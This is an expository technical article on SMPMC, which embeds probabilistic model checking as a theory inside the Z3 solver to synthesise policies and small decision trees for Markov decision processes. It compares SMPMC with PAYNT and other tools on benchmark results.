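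With exact fractions, the new method's speed advantage over the restart method shrinks, and on the virus problem the restart method is slightly faster. The floating-point runs used value iteration without a guaranteed error bound, so they risked a wrong refutation. Exact arithmetic removes that risk, but it roughly doubled the new method's running time on the cipher and the airport monitor.

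## Probabilistic model checking as a theory inside an SMT solver

In counterexample generalisation, the SMT solver fixes every parameter before the model checker runs, and a separate analysis then has to find which values caused a failure. SMPMC runs the model checker earlier, as a theory solver inside the SMT solver Z3. As Z3 fixes the parameters one by one, the theory solver calculates whether the choices so far can still be extended to a good policy. If they can't, Z3 learns a clause that excludes the combination, just as it does when two inequalities contradict each other. With a single known environment, every parameter belongs to the policy.

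### The predicate "viable"

Heck and colleagues define a theory with a single new symbol, the predicate "viable", which takes one argument per parameter. For a full assignment, "viable" is true if the resulting Markov chain's value is at least the threshold ν, and false otherwise. The theory consists of these facts, one for each permitted assignment, and everything that follows from them. Listing them all would require evaluating every candidate, so the theory solver works out only what the search needs.

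The synthesis problem then becomes a short formula:

constraints(p₁, …, pₙ) and viable(p₁, …, pₙ)

The constraints are an ordinary formula over bounded integers, which Z3 handles with its own procedures. The states and probabilities enter only through "viable". A solution gives every parameter a value, so it describes a policy that satisfies the constraints and reaches the threshold.

In the beetle example, the floor is a 3×3 grid. The beetle starts in the south-west corner and collects a reward of 1 at the target in the north-east corner. A fountain in the middle throws it in a random direction, each with probability 1/4. Four parameters give the beetle's direction on red, green, blue and yellow tiles. The beetle has to reach the target with certainty, so ν is 1, and the formula is "blue ≠ yellow and viable(red, green, blue, yellow)". Four directions for each of four colours make 256 assignments,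 and the constraint blue ≠ yellow leaves 192 of them.

### From a partial assignment to a conflict

Suppose Z3 has fixed some of the parameters. Call this partial assignment K. The theory solver then does the following.

1. It builds the induced MDP, which keeps the actions whose labels agree with K.
2. The model checker Storm computes the maximum value of this MDP, letting each state choose freely among its remaining actions.
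3. If the maximum is at least ν, the theory solver reports nothing and Z3 continues.
4. If the maximum is below ν, K is a conflict. The theory solver removes the parameters that play no part in it and reports the rest to Z3.

Theorem 5 of the paper justifies the conflict. The bounding theorem for coloured MDPs implies that every full assignment completing K has a value of at most the maximum, which is below ν. "Viable" is therefore false for all these assignments, but the formula requires it to be true.

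The theorem also covers formulas that contain "not viable". For these, the theory solver computes the minimum value of the induced MDP. If the minimum is at least ν, every completion of K reaches the threshold, so the solver reports a conflict. An engineer can therefore check all permitted candidates at once by asking for a permitted assignment that is not viable. If the answer is "unsatisfiable", every permitted candidate reaches the threshold. In the earlier example with the linked states s1 and s2, a threshold of 0.1 lets the theory solver refute "not viable" before Z3 has fixed any values.

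### Three colours become two

Heck and colleagues follow a search in which Z3 has chosen north on yellow, then south on red, then west on blue. The beetle starts on a yellow tile with a blue tile to its north, so it takes one step north and then pushes against the western wall forever. The induced MDP still has a choice on green, but the beetle never reaches a green tile. The maximum value is 0, and the three choices form a conflict.

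The beetle never gets to a red tile either, so its direction on red can't contribute to the conflict. The theory solver drops red and reports only "yellow north, blue west". This conflict excludes sixteen assignments, whereas one that included red would have excluded only four, one for each direction on green. Z3 also avoids trying the other three directions on red, each of which would fail for the same reason.

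The search could continue with yellow still set to north. The new clause then rules out west on blue, and the constraint rules out north. South on blue sends the beetle back to its starting tile, from which it goes north again, so the value is 0 and Z3 learns another conflict over the same two colours. Only east is left, which takes the beetle to the fountain. With west on red and east on green, this gives one of the solutions in the paper. The fountain may throw the beetle back several times, but the beetle reaches the target with probability 1.

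SMPMC uses the labels to decide which parameters to drop from a conflict. A label depends on a parameter if changing that parameter alone can turn an assignment that fits the label into one that does not. SMPMC keeps a parameter only if a reachable state of the induced MDP has an action whose label depends on it. By Theorem 6, what remains is still a conflict, because changing a dropped parameter affects only unreachable states and leaves the maximum the same. SMPMC stores each label as a partial assignment, so it only has to collect the parameters that occur in the labels of the reachable states.

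Heck and colleagues' proof of this theorem overlooks a complication with constraints. Under their definition, the induced MDP keeps an action only if some assignment agrees with its label, K and the constraints. Suppose every tile the beetle can reach is blue and the target lies directly north of the start. If K sets yellow to north, the constraint forbids north on blue, so the maximum is 0 and K is a conflict. But no reachable tile is yellow, so the theorem would remove yellow and leave a conflict with no choices. Z3 would then report that no policy exists, although choosing north on blue and west on yellow works.

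The problem disappears if the induced MDP depends only on K and Z3 handles the constraints. The maximum in this example is then 1, and there is no conflict to shrink. The implementation probably works this way, since comparing two partial assignments is easy, while checking the constraints separately for each action would need many extra solver calls.

### Why the search still reaches an answer

The test on partial assignments can miss conflicts. In the example with s1 and s2, neither candidate can reach a threshold of 0.6, but the first bound is too loose to show this. Deciding whether a partial assignment is a conflict is NP-hard, whereas the maximum value of an MDP can be computed in polynomial time, so a test based on that value can't catch every conflict unless P = NP.

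Once Z3 has fixed every parameter, each state has exactly one action left. The induced MDP is then a Markov chain, so its maximum equals its value and the test gives the right answer. In the example, Z3 tries both values of the shared parameter, gets a conflict each time and returns "unsatisfiable". Because there are finitely many assignments and every conflict excludes at least the current one, the search must end with either a solution or a proof that none exists. In the worst case, it evaluates every candidate individually and also wastes time on partial assignments.

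This argument assumes exact values. In their experiments, Heck and colleagues used Storm to compute values to a precision of 10⁻⁴, so a candidate whose value is that close to the threshold could be wrongly accepted or rejected.

SMPMC uses less of the model checker's output than abstraction refinement does, because it compares only one number with the threshold and leaves the choice of the next parameter to Z3. Heck and colleagues think this could be improved.

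SMPMC, however, can reuse the clauses it learns. When abstraction refinement discards a set of candidates, this has no effect on the sets it has yet to examine. In SMPMC, the clause that rules out "yellow north, blue west" applies for the rest of the search, whatever Z3 assigns to red and green. Z3 can also combine it with other clauses, including those that express the constraints.

### Compared with generalising from a full assignment

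A method that starts from a full assignment must work out which values can be left open again. Heck and colleagues point out that this generalisation is NP-hard. The task is easier in SMPMC because the conflict already omits the parameters that Z3 has not fixed, as the maximum allows for all their values. To remove more parameters from the conflict, the theory solver only needs to find the reachable states.

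Starting from a full assignment also requires extra care when the value must be at least some threshold. *Counterexample-Driven Synthesis for Probabilistic Program Sketches* gives an example in which the probability of reaching the goal must exceed 0.6. Half of the runs go straight from the start to a state where a parameter k decides whether they stay there forever or move on to the goal. The candidate with the value "stay" fails because these runs never reach the goal. The method must include that state, and with it k, in the explanation of the failure, because the requirement can be met with the value "move on". In SMPMC, k can't be wrongly left out in this way, because the maximum includes the possibility of moving on as long as k is open.

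The conflicts that SMPMC finds are not always the smallest possible, and their size depends on the order in which Z3 fixes the parameters. In the earlier example from the 2021 work of Andriushchenko and colleagues, X sends a run to s1 or s2, and Y decides the outcome in the remaining 0.2 of cases. A probability of failure of at most 0.3 means that at least 0.7 of the runs must end safely. If Z3 first fixes X so that the run goes to s1, at most 0.4 of the runs can end safely, so the conflict contains only X and excludes two candidates.

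If Z3 instead starts by giving Y its safe value, the maximum is 0.8 and there is no conflict yet. When Z3 then sets the other parameter so that the run goes to s1, the value is 0.4. The behaviour of s1 depends on Y, so Theorem 6 keeps both parameters and the conflict excludes only one candidate. The 2021 method would have used its bound for s1 to remove Y from the conflict. SMPMC gives up this way of shrinking conflicts so that each one takes much less computation.

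### How SMPMC connects to Z3

Heck and colleagues added their theory to Z3 through its user propagator, without having to rewrite the solver. *Satisfiability Modulo Custom Theories in Z3* (Bjørner, Eisenhofer and Kovács, 2023) introduced this feature for adding custom theories. A user propagator is a set of functions, called callbacks, that the user writes and Z3 calls when certain events occur during its search. The callbacks can report conflicts or add new formulas.

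Bjørner and Nachmanson report in *Navigating the Universe of Z3 Theory Solvers* that Z3 offered a more ambitious interface around 2010. Z3's developers later removed it because they could not properly integrate it with the way Z3 constructs solutions. The newer interface is mainly for Boolean variables and bit-vectors, so SMPMC represents each parameter as a bit-vector. For example, a direction for the beetle needs two bits.

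An earlier workshop paper, *User-Propagation for Custom Theories in SMT Solving* (Bjørner, Eisenhofer and Kovács, 2022), describes when Z3 calls each function. SMPMC relies on four of these functions.

| Callback | When Z3 calls it | What SMPMC does |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | A registered variable has received a value, meaning that all its bits are set | Tests the current partial assignment |
| Final | No decisions remain | Tests the full assignment |
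| Created | A user-defined function appears with new arguments | Registers the new occurrence of "viable" |
| Fresh | Z3 starts a second solver for a subproblem | Keeps track of the new solver, so that conflicts go to the right place |

Created and Fresh matter when the formula contains quantifiers, which SMPMC uses for policies that must work in several environments. Z3 calls Push when it makes a choice and Pop when it withdraws one, so a propagator can restore its earlier state. The Decide callback can replace Z3's choice of the next variable. A future version of SMPMC could use Decide to split on the parameter that matters most, as PAYNT does.

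The workshop paper uses the n-queens puzzle to show the benefit of adding constraints on demand. The goal is to place n queens on an n × n chessboard so that none attacks another. An ordinary encoding states all the rules before the search begins. The propagator instead compares each newly placed queen with those already on the board and reports a conflict if it attacks one of them. Finding a single solution with 60 queens took about 19 megabytes of memory with the propagator, compared with 84 for an ordinary bit-vector encoding and 128 for a purely Boolean one.

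Adding constraints on demand can be slower than stating them in advance. When Bjørner and colleagues generated all solutions, the fastest variant stated the rules in advance as Boolean clauses and used the propagator only to choose where to place the next queen. For "viable", however, stating every constraint in advance would require model checking all the candidates first.

A propagator's success also depends on the conflicts it finds. Bjørner and Nachmanson show this with an artificial constraint on sums of pairs of numbers. Z3 solves it after relatively few conflicts, but a small change to the condition makes it noticeably harder to solve.

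SMPMC spends most of its time on model checking, so it stores the result of each test in case the same test comes up again. Tests can recur because Z3 treats the propagator's conflicts as learned clauses, which it may delete. SMPMC also reuses data structures between similar models, and it runs no tests until Z3 reaches its first full assignment. If that assignment happens to give a good policy, the search ends without any work on partial assignments.

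Other researchers have connected SMT-style search to specialised engines for convex optimisation, planning and logics about transition systems. In *Satisfiability Modulo User Propagators*, Niemetz, Preiner and colleagues propose a general interface for SAT solvers, so that outside programs can follow and influence their search too.

### The alternative: one large formula

It is also possible to write the whole problem in linear real arithmetic and leave everything to the SMT solver. The robot on grey floor needed only a few equations. An appendix by Češka and colleagues gives the general version for a requirement that the expected cost of reaching the goal be at most κ. It has a real variable e(s) for the expected cost from each state s, and a yes-or-no variable σ(s, a) for each state and action, which is true if the policy picks a in s. The main constraints are:

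- e(start) ≤ κ
- e(s) = 0 for every goal state s
- if σ(s, a), then e(s) ≥ cost(s) + Σ P(s, a, s′) · e(s′), for every state s and action a
- exactly one σ(s, a) is true in each state, and the choices in different states agree on every shared parameter

An inequality is enough in the third line because, for a policy that reaches the goal with certainty, any numbers satisfying these constraints are at least as high as the true expected costs. So if e(start) is at most κ, the true expected cost from the start is too.

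The formula also has to exclude policies that never reach the goal. Suppose the beetle's steps have zero cost, and it is stuck against the western wall. Setting e to 0 on both the yellow and the blue tile satisfies the inequalities, so the policy would appear to reach the goal at zero cost. Češka and colleagues therefore add two yes-or-no variables per state, one for whether the policy can reach the goal from there and one for whether it does so with certainty. They also give each state a number, and a state counts as able to reach the goal only if it has a successor that can do so and has a higher number. Numbers can't keep rising around a loop, so two states on a loop can't both count as able to reach the goal only because of each other.

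This encoding is correct, but Češka and colleagues found it slower than their other methods, as they had expected. They did not report its running times. SMPMC often beats the baseline formula of Heck and colleagues by orders of magnitude.

One cause is the arithmetic, since a model with 20,000 states needs 20,000 real variables for the values alone and at least one inequality per state. Z3 has to handle them all with the simplex algorithm, whereas Storm can use value iteration, which is much faster. Heck and colleagues note that mixed-integer linear programs, which represent the policy's choices as integers, have the same drawback.

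The formula also lacks bounds on what the open choices can achieve. In the example with s1 and s2, one call to the model checker was enough to rule out a threshold of 0.8. In the corresponding formula for probabilities, the inequalities for s1 apply only after the solver has picked an action there. Until then, the value of s1 could be anything up to 1, so the arithmetic solver finds no contradiction. The solver has to try the actions to find one, because the formula does not state that no action in s1 achieves more than 0.9. With many such choices, the number of cases can grow exponentially, as it does in Monniaux's chain of stages.

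## Policies that must work in several environments and fit a given shape

The searches described so far assumed a single known environment. Often several versions are possible, for example because an obstacle could stand in different places. SMPMC handles this with a second group of parameters, the uncontrollable ones, which describe the environment. The solver chooses only the controllable parameters, which make up the policy. The resulting problem, which Heck and colleagues call robust constrained feasibility, is to decide whether one setting of the controllable parameters reaches the threshold for every permitted setting of the uncontrollable ones.

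With x for the policy and y for the environment, the formula is:

there is an x such that, for all y: constraints(x, y) → viable(x, y)

The arrow means that the policy has to reach the threshold only in environments that the constraints permit. As written, the formula also accepts a policy for which the constraints permit no environment. Heck and colleagues exclude such policies in advance and also give a longer formula that excludes them explicitly.

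In the coloured MDP, each of the agent's actions has one version per environment, labelled with both the environment and the agent's choice. A full assignment still leaves a single Markov chain.

### One policy for all, one for each, or a good average

Robust feasibility is easy to confuse with two other problems. Suppose that three policies have these values in two environments:

| Policy | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Average | Worst case |
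|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

With a threshold of 0.6, only C is robust. A has the best average, but it fails in environment 2. If the agent can find out which environment it is in before it starts, it can use A in environment 1 and B in environment 2, and reach at least 0.9 in both. With a threshold of 0.7, each environment has a policy that meets the threshold, and A meets it on average, but none of the three policies is robust.

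An average also requires a probability for each environment, and there may be no basis for choosing these probabilities. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, give the example of experts who disagree about how to model a problem. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) warns that optimising the average under arbitrary probabilities can hide poor behaviour in one of the models.

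Finding a separate policy for each environment is the easiest of these problems, because a model checker can solve the MDPs one at a time. Deciding whether a single memoryless policy works in all of them is NP-complete (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2024, *Policies Grow on Trees*). The agent can't see which environment it is in, so it must take the same action in a given state in every environment.

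Memory can help a policy here, because what happens during a run may reveal the environment. SMPMC only considers policies with a fixed amount of memory. Having several environments does not always make the problem harder in theory. According to *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026), maximising the reward over a finite number of steps is PSPACE-complete both for one POMDP and for a set of them. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and they are probably harder than NP-complete ones.

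### Proposing a policy and trying to defeat it

Z3 deals with the words "for all y" through model-based quantifier instantiation, which works as a loop:

1. Z3 proposes values for the controllable parameters.
2. It inserts them into the formula and searches for a permitted environment in which this policy misses the threshold.
3. If there is no such environment, the policy is robust and the search ends.
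4. Otherwise Z3 adds the failure as a new constraint, which excludes this policy and possibly others, and returns to step 1.

If the constraints rule out every policy, the answer is "unsatisfiable". As with a known environment, the loop must end because there are finitely many policies.

In a harder version of the beetle example, the beetle may start in the south-west, south-east or north-west corner. Two uncontrollable parameters give the coordinates of the start, and a constraint limits them to these corners. In the run that Heck and colleagues describe, Z3 first proposes west on red, east on green, east on blue and north on yellow, a policy that solved the problem with a known start in the south-west. The search for a bad start then finds that the beetle never reaches the target from the south-east corner, and Z3 records this failure. Its next proposal changes red to east and green to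 north, and this policy works from all three corners. The 192 permitted policies and three starts form 576 combinations, but Z3 found a solution after only one failed proposal.

The search for an environment in which the policy is not viable also uses SMPMC's theory solver. Once Z3 has fixed the policy, only the environment's choices remain open in the induced MDP. If the minimum value over those choices reaches the threshold, one call proves that the policy works in every environment. The minimum can be too pessimistic because it allows the environment to change from state to state during a run. In that case, Z3 also has to fix environment parameters.

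Heck and colleagues also extended PAYNT's abstraction refinement to several environments to compare it with SMPMC. The extended version finds the best policy for one environment and reopens any decisions that the policy never reaches in that environment. It then tries to complete the policy for the next environment, and so on. If the policy fails in an environment, PAYNT compares it with the best policy for that environment and uses the difference to decide where to split.

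### A decision tree as a set of constraints

Because the policy's parameters are ordinary variables in Z3, an engineer can also require the policy to have a certain shape. Heck and colleagues require a decision tree with a fixed number of nodes. Each inner node compares one feature of the state, such as a coordinate, with a threshold, and the result determines which of its two children comes next. Each leaf specifies an action.

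For each node, the formula contains five variables:

- a yes-or-no flag for whether the node is a leaf
- the number of the feature it tests
- an integer that serves as the threshold in a test and as the action in a leaf
- the index of its left child
- the index of its right child

Further constraints ensure that the nodes form a tree. With N nodes, exactly (N + 1)/2 must be leaves, and every node except the root must have exactly one parent. Each node has a function from states to actions. A leaf's function always returns the leaf's action, while an inner node's function returns the result of whichever child the comparison selects. The last constraint requires the policy to agree with the root's function in every state.

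The robot on four cells gives a small example. Let y be 0 in the southern row and 1 in the northern row. With full sight, the policy that drives north and then east fits into a tree with three nodes:

| Node | Leaf? | Feature | Threshold or action | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | y | 1 | nodes 1 and 2 |
| 1 | yes | none | east | none |
| 2 | yes | none | north | none |

The robot drives east if y is at least 1 and north otherwise. A one-node tree takes the same action everywhere and has value 0. For a threshold of 0.7, the formula is therefore unsatisfiable with one node and satisfiable with three, so three is the minimum.

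The same reasoning works for larger trees. Every inner node has two children, so the number of nodes is always odd. If the solver proves that no tree with one or three nodes works and then finds a five-node tree that does, five is the minimum. The proof for three nodes would be enough, because a three-node tree with the same action in both leaves behaves like a single leaf. Trying the small sizes first is still sensible because they usually take little time.

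How small the tree can be depends on which tests it may use. In Volk and colleagues' board game, the policy computed by Storm needs a tree with 15 layers. The researchers then added tests for which type of remaining fruit is most plentiful, and let PAYNT search for a policy as well as a tree. Within a minute it found a small tree whose rule is roughly to pick that type. Both changes were needed, because the original tests could not express the rule compactly, and Storm's policy makes arbitrary choices that are hard to compress whatever tests are available.

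### Rocks-6-4

In the benchmark Rocks-6-4, an agent must collect four rocks on a 6 × 6 grid without knowing where they are. A policy that visits every cell works for all positions of the rocks. SMPMC took 1.2 seconds to prove that no tree with one node is good enough and 16 seconds to rule out trees with three nodes. It found a tree with five nodes after 249 seconds, so this tree is minimal.

The tree has only two tests and three leaves, so it can use at most three actions. The agent still covers the whole grid because, with probability 0.1, it slips to the left of its direction of travel. These slips carry it from one line of cells to the next, and over time its route becomes a spiral that passes through every cell. The agent doesn't need to remember where it has been, because if it misses a rock on one pass, it will eventually reach that rock on another.

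The table shows how the search went for this and two other benchmarks, with a limit of 30 minutes per size.

| Nodes | Rocks-6-4 | Refuel-04 | Catch-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none exists, 1.2 s | none exists, 0.5 s | none exists, 1.3 s |
| 3 | none exists, 16 s | none exists, 0.6 s | none exists, 3.4 s |
| 5 | found, 249 s | none exists, 1.2 s | none exists, 33 s |
| 7 | found, 216 s | found, 1.6 s | none exists, 749 s |
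| 9 | found, 1,135 s | found, 1.9 s | no answer |
| 11 | no answer | found, 6.0 s | no answer |
| 13 | found, 1,192 s | found, 3.7 s | no answer |
| 15 | no answer | found, 5.4 s | no answer |

A suitable 11-node tree exists for Rocks-6-4, because tests can be added to the five-node tree without changing its behaviour. SMPMC did not find one in time, since larger trees give it far more possibilities to search. For Catch-5, the only known result is that a robust tree would need at least nine nodes.

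The restriction to small trees made Rocks-6-4 easier to solve. When Heck and colleagues dropped this restriction and accepted any memoryless policy, SMPMC found no policy within 30 minutes. Z3 then had to choose an action for each state separately, with 8.5 · 10³²⁸ possible assignments. In a small tree, a few choices determine the actions in all states, so the theory solver can reject bad policies much earlier. The baseline that encodes the whole problem in linear real arithmetic did not solve Rocks-6-4 for any of the eight tree sizes.

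### A game against the environment

*Policies Grow on Trees* had introduced Rocks-6-4 a year earlier as an example that its method handles badly. The method is for agents that learn which environment they are in before they start. For instance, a delivery robot scans a room for chairs and then plans its way to a desk. The manufacturer wants a 99% success rate in every room where that rate is achievable, using as few different policies as possible.

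The result is a policy tree. Unlike the decision trees above, it branches on features of the environment, such as the position of a chair, and each leaf contains either a complete policy or the verdict that no policy works there. To build the tree, Andriushchenko and colleagues turn the set of MDPs into a game. In each state, Player 1 picks an action to try to reach the goal, and Player 2 then tries to prevent this by picking the environment in which the action takes effect.

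Player 2 is free to pick the same environment every time. So if Player 1 has a policy that reaches the threshold whatever Player 2 does, that policy reaches it in every environment. In a second calculation, the two players cooperate. If they still can't reach the threshold, no policy reaches it in any of the environments. When neither calculation is conclusive, the method splits the set of environments and repeats the procedure on each part.

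In a small example from the paper with two environments, the game has value 0.6 and cooperation achieves 0.8. For a threshold of 0.5, the game yields one policy that works in both environments. For 0.9, no policy works in either environment, because even cooperation achieves only 0.8. A threshold of 0.7 lies between the two values, so neither would settle the question, and the method would look at each environment separately.

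After building the tree, the method merges policies that agree wherever both are in use. On one planetary rover benchmark, this reduced 38,000 policies to 69. The table shows some of the final results.

| Benchmark | Environments | Policies | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodge-3 | 94 million | 246 | 24 min |
| Obstacles-10-9 | about 400 million | 2,672 | 275 s |
| UAV-work | about 2 million | 6 | 118 s |
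| UAV-roz | about 4,000 | 1 | 36 s |
| Rocks-6-4 | 6,561 | 2,238 | 108 s |

On Dodge-3, solving the MDPs one by one covered only 3.7% of them in 24 hours. On Rocks-6-4, however, solving them one by one was about five times faster than using the game. Player 2 can change the environment during a run, so it can always move a rock out of the agent's way, and the game therefore yields no policy for any set of two or more environments. As a result, the method split the set until every environment had its own leaf. Merging afterwards still left 2,238 policies, although one would have been enough.

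Andriushchenko and colleagues also tried a weaker opponent, which picks the environment at random in each step. This optimises a kind of average, and each calculation is much faster than solving the game. But the resulting policies worked in fewer environments, so the method had to split more often. It ran out of time on three of the large benchmarks that it could solve with the original game, including Dodge-3.

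### Improving a policy on its worst environment

In *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025) look for a single policy, as SMPMC does, but their method cannot prove that none exists. Their policies are finite-state controllers that choose actions and memory updates at random, with probabilities that the method adjusts gradually. PAYNT finds the environment in which the current policy does worst. The method then takes ten small steps to improve the policy in that environment, and PAYNT searches again.

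As in quantifier instantiation, each round uses an environment in which the policy does badly. SMPMC uses that environment to rule out policies permanently, whereas the gradient method only takes a small step to improve the current policy. A step that helps in one environment may hurt in another, so the worst-case value can fall from one round to the next. The method therefore keeps the best policy it has found. This policy is not guaranteed to be close to the best possible one, but its worst-case value is known because PAYNT has checked the policy against the whole set of environments.

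In the paper's introductory example, an agent must get past an obstacle that could be in one of three places. The agent cannot see its own position, but it can tell whether there is an obstacle in its row. A policy optimised for one of these places hits the obstacle at least once on average in at least one of the other two cases. The robust policy uses two memory states to locate the obstacle, and in all three cases its expected penalty is at most 2% of the penalty for hitting the obstacle once.

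The experiments covered six benchmarks with between 81 and about 131,000 environments, and each method had one hour. The comparison methods could not handle the full sets, so they received ten environments each. Some optimised a policy for each environment and kept the one with the best worst case. Others merged the ten into one POMDP with equal probabilities and so optimised the average.

On the largest benchmark, a power manager, the best of these policies reached 64% of the gradient method's worst-case value over all environments. When Galesloot and colleagues trained the gradient method on only the same ten environments, it reached 91%, so the smaller training set explains part of the gap, but most of the gradient method's advantage came from optimising the worst case. On a network-scheduling benchmark with 140 environments, averaging did slightly better than the gradient method, probably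 because ten environments were representative enough.

Picking a random environment in each round, instead of the worst one, gave similar results on the network benchmark but much worse and less stable results on the power manager. The power manager has so many environments that random picks rarely include the difficult ones.

### Small trees for a single environment

The tool dtPAYNT searches for small decision trees too, but only for one MDP with known probabilities. It limits the tree's depth (the number of tests on the longest path) rather than the number of nodes. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a slippery maze. The best policy takes 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree of depth 4. If an average of 13.3 steps is acceptable, depth 2 is enough.

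The maze shows why it can be a mistake to compute the best policy first and compress it afterwards. dtPAYNT therefore searches through sets of trees with abstraction refinement:

1. For a set of trees, it builds an MDP that offers in each state every action that at least one of the trees would take there.
2. A model checker finds the best policy of this MDP. If it is no better than the best tree so far, dtPAYNT discards the set.
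3. Otherwise Z3 tries to write the policy as one of the trees in the set. If this works, dtPAYNT has a new best tree and is finished with the set.
4. If it doesn't work, Z3 returns a few states whose actions don't fit into one tree. dtPAYNT looks for a parameter, such as the threshold of a test, that would need two values at once, and splits the set there.

dtPAYNT can stop its search at any time and return the best tree so far. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared it with OMDT, which writes the whole problem as one mixed-integer program, on 19 models with tree depths up to 6 and a 20-minute limit. OMDT usually found better trees for models with fewer than 3,000 state-action pairs, where solving one hard program takes less time than solving many easier problems. On most of the larger models dtPAYNT was clearly better, and OMDT sometimes returned trees that did worse than choosing actions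 at random.

Another comparison was with dtControl, which quickly turns a given policy into a tree but does not look for the smallest one. For a fixed policy, Z3 can find a tree of minimal depth. On a resource-gathering model, this tree had 7 tests, compared with 248 for dtControl. But on a small model called sys-2 it had 67 tests, compared with 41 for dtControl, because a shallow tree can be very wide. A revised version of *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* reports similar results for dtPAYNT. On three models, dtPAYNT reached the optimal value with 2 to 16 times fewer tests than dtControl, but on two others it needed more.

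dtPAYNT has trouble with larger models. Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026), in *dtControl 2+ε*, tested it on 38 benchmarks, most of which had between 40,000 and 500,000 states. It ran out of time on most of them, and on over half of the rest its trees were larger than those of their own tool. That tool starts from an optimal policy and drops decisions that hardly affect the value. It then simplifies the tree and uses Storm to check that the result is within a chosen distance ε of the optimum.

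For a robot on a slippery hillside, the older dtControl used 33 nodes to represent the optimal policy. The new tool used 21 without loss of value, and five when Kinská and colleagues allowed the probability of success to drop by 0.001. They don't prove that five is the minimum. When they allowed a loss of 0.01, a single node was enough for nearly half of the benchmarks, which means that the same preferred action was good enough everywhere.

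## Measured limits on finite models

Heck and colleagues published their evaluation of SMPMC in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026. They tested it on 372 benchmarks, each of which asks whether a policy of a given format reaches a given threshold. Each run had one processor core, 16 GB of memory and 30 minutes. SMPMC solved 262 benchmarks, either by finding a policy or by proving that none exists. They ran every experiment three times, and the numbers of solved benchmarks did not change.

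The benchmarks come from research on probabilistic programs, planning under partial observability and sets of environments. All are finite models with known probabilities, and none contains a trained neural network. The results therefore apply to searching for small controllers and trees, not to checking policies produced by reinforcement learning.

| Class | Benchmarks | SMPMC | PAYNT, refinement | PAYNT, counterexamples | Single formula |
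|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust decision trees | 112 | 77 | – | – | 24 |
| Constrained policies, one environment | 72 | 54 | – | 54 | 31 |
| Robust policies | 82 | 43 | 43 | – | 7 |
| Plain synthesis | 106 | 88 | 86 | 24 | 30 |

A dash means the method does not support the class. "Single formula" is the baseline that encodes the whole problem in linear real arithmetic and passes it to Z3.

### Reading the counts

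The 112 benchmarks on robust trees consist of 14 models, each tested with eight tree sizes from 1 to 15 nodes. This gives easy models a lot of weight. For example, one rover model has a good tree with a single node, so good trees exist at every size, and SMPMC gets eight successes from that model. Counting models is more informative. SMPMC found the smallest possible tree for nine of the 14 and proved only a lower bound on the size for the other five. Of its 77 answers, 37 are proofs that no tree of the given size works.

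SMPMC solved every benchmark in this class that the single formula solved, about 20 times faster on average, and 53 others. But the single formula is a weak baseline. Heck and colleagues wrote it themselves because they knew of no existing tool that could handle the class.

On constrained policies, SMPMC and PAYNT's counterexample method solved the same number of benchmarks, and each solved only one that the other did not. This class consists of eight models with eight tree sizes each, plus eight problems with a limit on the cost of the implementation. Each method was much faster than the other on some benchmarks. On a maze with a cost limit, SMPMC found a solution in 0.5 seconds, while PAYNT took 134 seconds. SMPMC took 604 seconds to prove that no three-node tree works for one of the drone models, while PAYNT took 11 seconds.

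For robust policies, SMPMC and PAYNT solved the same number of benchmarks, but each solved 16 that the other could not. Together they solved 59 of the 82. Heck and colleagues also tried a second way of extending PAYNT to several environments, which uses abstraction refinement on the environments as well as on the policies. It solved 40 benchmarks, including five of SMPMC's 16. Neither version of PAYNT solved the other 11.

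In plain synthesis, where there is one environment and no extra constraint, SMPMC and PAYNT's refinement together solved 99 of the 106 benchmarks. No method in the comparison solved the other seven. PAYNT's counterexample method does not support 57 of these benchmarks, so its total in the table understates its performance. It and the hybrid each solved about half of the remaining 49. Outside robust trees, SMPMC is about as strong as PAYNT overall, and the two often fail on different problems.

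### What predicts the running time

The detailed results do not show that larger models, or models with more possible policies, are harder. The table shows some of SMPMC's runs in plain and robust synthesis. In each iteration, the model checker presumably tests one assignment.

| Benchmark | States | Assignments | Answer | Iterations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power manager | 1,652,566 | 4.3 · 10⁷ | policy found | 2 | 46 s |
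| 4x3-95, three memory states | 54 | 3.2 · 10¹⁴ | none exists | 575,661 | 709 s |
| Rover, several environments | 17,003 | 4.3 · 10⁶⁰⁸ | policy found | 19 | 4.8 s |
| Obstacles-8-3, two memory states | 936 | 8.6 · 10²³ | no answer | – | over 30 min |
| Maze-alex, three memory states | 35 | 1.1 · 10¹⁴ | policy found | 152,265 | 197 s |
| Maze-alex, three memory states | 35 | 1.1 · 10¹⁴ | none exists | 1 | 0.6 s |

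The power manager has about 30,000 times as many states as 4x3-95, but SMPMC solved it much faster. The rover model has far more assignments than the obstacle model but took under five seconds.

Running time is the number of iterations multiplied by the time per iteration. The number of states mainly affects the time per iteration, which was about 1.2 milliseconds on 4x3-95 and about 18 milliseconds on a box-pushing problem with 20,880 states. The power manager took more than 20 seconds per iteration, including the time to build the model, but this hardly matters because two iterations were enough.

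The number of iterations varies far more, and it probably depends on how early in the search the bound drops below the threshold and how few parameters the resulting conflicts contain. This explanation is an inference from the tables, which do not record the sizes of the conflicts or when Z3 found them.

The total number of assignments matters little because the fraction that a conflict excludes depends only on the parameters it involves. If every parameter has four values, a conflict over two parameters excludes one sixteenth of all assignments, whether there are a thousand of them or 10⁶⁰⁰. A conflict over twenty parameters excludes about one in 10¹². When no policy exists, the conflicts must together exclude every assignment, so the number of iterations indicates how large a share each conflict excludes on average. A version of the rover problem without a solution took three iterations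 for the same 10⁶⁰⁸ assignments. By contrast, SMPMC took 22 iterations on a small query problem with 16 assignments, more than checking every assignment would have taken.

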